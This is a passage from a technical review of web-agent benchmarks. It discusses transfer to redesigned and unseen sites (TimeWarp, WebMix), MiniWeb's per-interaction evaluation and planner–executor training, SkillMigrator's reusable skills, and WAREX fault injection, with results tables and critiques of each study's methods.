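Training on five versions worked much better. Qwen3-4B scored 29.7% on the unseen version 6, solving about seven more tasks than the untrained model. Ishmam and Marino attribute this to the variety of designs. But five versions also supply about five times as many training runs, and they report that scores rise roughly in line with the number of runs. As with VeriEnv's rebuilt sites, only a comparison with equal numbers of runs would separate the two explanations.

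An agent's input format also affects how well it handles a redesign. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, scored 19.4% to 27.5% across the six versions when it received the accessibility tree, but 2.6% to 21.4% when it received screenshots with numbered boxes. Numbered screenshots are the standard format for WebArena-Lite, so a score from that harness may be a poor guide to how an agent would perform after a redesign.

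Ishmam and Marino also found that agents that had learned from GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes on TimeWarp did significantly better on WebArena-Lite than agents that had learned only from its actions. But training a model on WebArena-Lite's data before TimeWarp's lowered its score on TimeWarp, apparently because what it had learned from WebArena's sites interfered.

### WebMix's tests with whole sites left out

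*TimeWarp* tests models on new versions of known sites. Ishmam and colleagues also left out whole sites, both on TimeWarp and on the 154-task second version of WebArena-Lite, to see whether a model could adapt to a new site without more training. Their method, WebMix, has three steps.

1. For each known site, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they add to an otherwise unchanged model.
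2. A program visits the new site, and a language model writes a short manual of its menus, search and forms.
3. A small network reads the manual and decides how much of each adapter to use. The new adapter is ΔW = c₁ΔW₁ + … + c_KΔW_K, where ΔW₁ to ΔW_K are the existing adapters and the weights c are positive and add up to 1.

When TimeWarp's version 1 was left out, the network built the new adapter from 81% of version 2's adapter and 17% of version 3's, so it relied on the versions with the most similar designs.

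The table compares WebMix with ordinary training, which produces one adapter from all the training sites. "Unseen" means the test site or version was left out of training, and "seen" means it was included. All figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Untrained | Ordinary training, unseen | Ordinary training, seen | WebMix, unseen | WebMix, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
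| Qwen3.5-4B, WebArena-Lite-v2 sites | 21.9 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 34.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TimeWarp sites | 22.9 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TimeWarp versions | 18.3 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebArena-Lite-v2 sites | 6.3 | 12.1 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TimeWarp sites | 7.5 | 8.3 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TimeWarp versions | 6.6 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

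With ordinary training, leaving out the test site lowered scores by 8 to 12 points, while leaving out one version of a site lowered them by only 1 or 2. A redesign therefore seems to matter much less than a new site if the agent has trained on several other designs of the same site. But an agent usually knows only the current design. The single-version results in *TimeWarp*, where a model lost half of its successes, are a better guide to that case.

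The scores on unseen sites after ordinary training are the clearest evidence of zero-shot transfer in the table. On WebArena-Lite-v2, Qwen3.5-4B gained 7.4 points, or about 11 tasks, from training on the four sites other than the test site. Training on the test site as well added another 8.9 points. Murty and colleagues found a similar split between the two gains on the full WebArena.

Even here, the shop may not have been entirely new to the model, because one of the four training sites was the administration side of the same kind of shop software. The shop's score rose the most of the five sites, from 26.5% to 37.9%. The training and test tasks also come from the same benchmark, so the model could have learned what kind of answer WebArena's rules accept.

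WebMix isn't strictly zero-shot on new sites. The untrained model first attempts one practice task there, and the manual includes the correct steps for that task with the answer removed, which is close to a worked example. WebMix scored 33.8% on TimeWarp's unseen sites with the manual and 29.2% without it. With three and five practice tasks instead of one, it scored 30.4% and 30.8%. Ishmam and colleagues chose one task after comparing scores on these same sites, so the 33.8% is probably a little too high. This is less of a concern for the WebArena-Lite-v2 result, because they report these comparisons only on TimeWarp.

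### MiniWeb's 65 sites and 37 types of interaction

Testing an agent on a redesigned site shows whether it fails but not which skill failed. Pham-Dinh and colleagues designed MiniWeb to identify the skill. It has 65 self-hosted websites in 15 areas, including banking, health, shopping, government and office software. The sites share a fictional town and company, and actions on one can affect another. For example, a purchase produces a receipt in the mail program.

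To decide what to test, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 label the interactions in 15,727 tasks from WebArena, WebShop, WebVoyager and Mind2Web. WebShop is an older benchmark for finding and buying products. The team merged near-duplicates, added interactions that those benchmarks miss, and grouped the resulting 37 types into seven families. A coding agent then built sites that support them. Six people wrote 369 tasks, each a chain of interactions, and recorded themselves completing them.

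In one MiniWeb task, the agent has to search a map site for "coffee", set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a café called Cedar Cup Coffee. Fara1.5-4B, a small web agent, opened the right café but did not set the rating filter. A check of the final page would have passed this run. MiniWeb checks each interaction separately, and the task succeeds only if all of them pass.

This has part of the same problem as step matching, since an agent can fail for taking a sensible shortcut. In the café task the verdict is fair because the user asked for the filter. If a task didn't mention the filter, the evaluation would need to accept other routes.

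MiniWeb's verdicts are fairly reliable. A program checks the requests the site received, and an LLM judge reads the screenshots. In an audit of 120 runs, weighted to represent all the runs, the judge agreed with a person on 92.2% of tasks, and the program did on 88.9%. A second person agreed with the first on 93.2% of the runs that neither marked as unsure.

The team ran ten untrained open agents on all 369 tasks. Their success rates ranged from 25.5% to 54.7%. The next table shows the lowest and highest share of interactions an agent passed in each family.

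| Family | Examples | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Following a menu, getting directions | 54% | 79% |
| Text entry | Searching, sending a message | 39% | 63% |
| Selection | Using a drop-down list, sorting, choosing dates | 25% | 60% |
| Forms | Logging in, booking, paying | 27% | 62% |
| Files and clipboard | Uploading, exporting, copying | 20% | 61% |
| Reasoning | Reading, counting or comparing values | 26% | 64% |
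| Dragging and gestures | Moving a slider, drawing a signature | 0% | 24% |

Models with similar success rates can have different abilities. Qwen3.5-9B completed 54.7% of the tasks and Fara1.5-4B completed 53.1%, but Fara1.5-4B scored 8 points higher on navigation and 6 points lower on selection.

All ten agents did worst on dragging. Together they passed 12.4% of these interactions, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest family of interactions. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but failed during the gesture or just after it. An agent usually plans the whole movement from one screenshot and sees the resulting value only after letting go, so a small error in position gives the wrong result.

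These figures rest on only 17 dragging interactions per agent. The six agents built for web or computer use passed 9.0% of them, against 18.0% for the four general models, and the team suggests that web training neglects rare interactions. That difference is 9 passes out of 102 against 12 out of 68, which could be chance, and one of the six agents, Fara-7B, has no drag action. All ten models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The team left out the strongest commercial models because of their cost, so the results don't show whether those models have the same weakness.

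### Why small weaknesses add up

Longer chains fail more often. If an agent passes a single interaction with probability p, and each interaction succeeds or fails independently, it completes a chain of n interactions with probability pⁿ. Averaged over the ten agents, p was 62%, and the actual success rate was within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62ⁿ at every length. For a three-part task such as the one about the café, the rule gives 0.62³, or 24%. If p rose to 72%, agents would complete the same task 37% of the time.

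A benchmark's success rate therefore depends on the length of its tasks as well as the agent's skill. By the team's labels, WebArena tasks need 2.2 interactions on average and WebVoyager tasks need 2.9, so an agent equally skilled on both would tend to score lower on WebVoyager.

Under this rule, practising single interactions should greatly improve success on full tasks. The team tested this with 3,128 short practice runs, nearly all on a single interaction, from 52 of the sites. They held out the other 13 sites, including a flight and hotel booking site, a dating site and a customer database. After practice, Qwen3.5-4B's success on single interactions at those 13 sites rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its success on the 62 complete tasks there rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%.

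### The transfer results

The same practice lowered the model's scores on WebArena-Lite-v2, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The model had practised on runs that ended after one or two interactions, so it stopped too early on longer tasks. On WebArena-Lite-v2, its median run fell from 40 steps to 8.

Early stopping was only part of the problem. With the final "done" step removed from the training runs, the model kept going until its step budget ran out, but it scored only 22.5% on WebArena-Lite-v2.

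The team then added a planner, an untrained copy of the model that looks at the page, chooses the next part of the task and writes a short instruction, such as setting a filter. The trained model, called the executor, carries out that instruction in at most 15 actions and reports back. Each part is about as long as the runs the executor was trained on.

The table gives the success rate, in percent, of each Qwen3.5-4B setup. "Complete-task training" uses a similar amount of data from the same 52 sites, but the data comes from runs of whole tasks instead of single interactions.

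| Arrangement | MiniWeb's held-out sites (62 tasks) | WebArena-Lite-v2 (154) | WebArena-Lite-v2 without forum and GitLab (105) | WebVoyager (536) | Online-Mind2Web (280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| One agent, skill training | 39.2 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner, untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner, executor with complete-task training | 47.8 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
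| Planner, executor with skill training | 58.1 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

The planner with the skill-trained executor beat the untrained single agent on every test, by 9.3 points on WebArena-Lite-v2, 20.0 on WebVoyager and 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web. Only part of this gain comes from training, because the planner also changes the harness. With the planner in both setups, skill training the executor added 5.6 points on both WebArena-Lite-v2 and WebVoyager, and 12.1 on Online-Mind2Web. The planner also doubled the average number of model calls per task on WebArena-Lite-v2, from 29 to 58.

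The team removed outdated or impossible tasks and sites that blocked its network from the live benchmarks, so the live scores are not comparable with scores on the full benchmarks. Each live score also comes from a single run.

MiniWeb's held-out sites are a weaker test of transfer than the other benchmarks. The same coding agent built both the held-out and training sites on the same server, so they may share design patterns that the executor could learn.

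WebArena-Lite isn't a completely clean test of transfer either, because two of the training sites, a forum and a code-hosting site, contain data taken from WebArena's own forum and GitLab. An executor trained on those sites may already have seen some of the posts and projects that appear in the test. The team therefore also reports results for the 105 tasks on the shop, its administration pages and the map.

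On those 105 tasks, the full arrangement still beat the untrained single agent by 8.9 points, with a p-value of 0.001 in a paired test. Skill training added 4.8 points to the planner's score, but with a p-value of 0.10, chance could explain the gain. Skill training and complete-task training differed by only 0.7 points, less than one task.

On Online-Mind2Web, skill training beat complete-task training by 10.7 points (p < 0.001). The WebArena-Lite results alone would have given little reason to prefer either kind of training. Online-Mind2Web has more tasks, but its 136 websites probably also require a wider range of interactions, where skill training should help most.

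### Reusing stored skills on other kinds of site

MiniWeb trains skills into the model's weights, but an agent can also store a skill as a short program and call it when a similar page appears. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such programs carry over from one kind of site to another.

The SkillMigrator system stores a skill as a purpose, a fixed sequence of actions, a list of blanks to fill and an outline of the page where the skill worked. A skill learned from submitting a forum post has blanks for a title and a body. On the shop's administration site, SkillMigrator can use the same skill to write a product review, because it matches the title to "Summary" and the body to "Review".

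To choose a skill, the system scores each one as 0.6 × T + 0.4 × L. T measures how similar the skill's description is to the current goal and page. L measures how similar the page outlines are, and equals 1 − E/S, where E is the number of edits needed to turn one outline into the other and S is the size of the larger outline. If no skill scores at least 0.20, the model acts step by step as usual.

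When SkillMigrator chose skills by wording alone, without using the outline, its success rate on WebArena fell from 45.7% to 39.2%, close to the 38.5% achieved by an agent with no stored skills.

On Mind2Web, the researchers compared success on new tasks, new websites and new types of site, using GPT-4.1. PolySkill is an earlier system that shares skills only between sites of the same type.

| Stored skills | New task | New website | New type of site |
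|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| PolySkill, fixed before the test | 55.4% | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| SkillMigrator, fixed before the test | 54.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| SkillMigrator, adding skills during the test | 62.7% | 60.5% | 63.0% |

With skills fixed in advance, both systems gained about 1 to 2 points on new tasks and new websites and lost 2 to 3 points on new types of site. Differences this small could be chance, and the LLM judge that scored the results agrees with people about 85% of the time. When SkillMigrator could learn new skills during the test, stored skills helped less as the sites became less familiar, adding 8.9 points on new tasks, 4.3 on new websites and 0.7 on new types of site.

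SkillMigrator reuses skills more often than PolySkill on new types of site, 28.1% of the time against 22.7% with fixed skills, and this saves model calls. On WebArena, it needed 5.4 model actions per successful task, compared with PolySkill's 5.9. He, Cui and colleagues describe the success rates as matched, but PolySkill completed 49.3% of the 812 tasks, about 29 more than SkillMigrator. The experiment shows that an agent can recognise the same form on a different kind of site, but not that this helps it complete more tasks.

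### Interactions and faults that WebArena-Lite leaves out

WebArena-Lite can measure transfer only for the interactions its tasks require. Pham-Dinh and colleagues produced 52,207 labels for the tasks from the four older benchmarks, and none of them is for dragging, drawing, setting a slider, signing a document, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. The closest is filtering by price, which can involve a slider and makes up 0.3% of the labels. Only 28 labels involve writing a file.

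WebArena is the most varied of the four, but it is still narrow. The team measured variety as the exponential of the entropy of the labels, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of labels for interaction type i. This equals the number of types in use when all of them are equally common. WebArena scored 9.6 out of a possible 36, compared with 3.4 for WebShop and 32.8 for MiniWeb's training runs. The WebArena labels cover all 812 of its tasks, and WebArena-Lite is a subset of those tasks, so it can't include interaction types that the full set lacks.

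WebArena-Lite's harness also handles logins itself, and the original WebArena action list has no drag action. An agent could therefore score 100% on the benchmark without moving a slider, signing a form, uploading a document or logging in. Many job applications and insurance claims require at least one of these.

Self-hosted copies also leave out the faults of the live web, but researchers can add these without building new sites. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes software that alters the traffic between the browser and the website. It can delay a page, break its scripts, add a pop-up or a new button, or imitate attacks. It works with any benchmark that runs over a network, and its developers applied it to three popular ones. To let the software alter encrypted pages, the tester has to install a security certificate, which some company networks don't allow.

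A tester could use the same method on WebArena-Lite by running an agent on its 165 tasks twice, once normally and once with faults. Both runs would use the same evaluator, so a paired test would show how much of the score depends on pages always loading correctly. The comparison would still cover only the interactions in those tasks.
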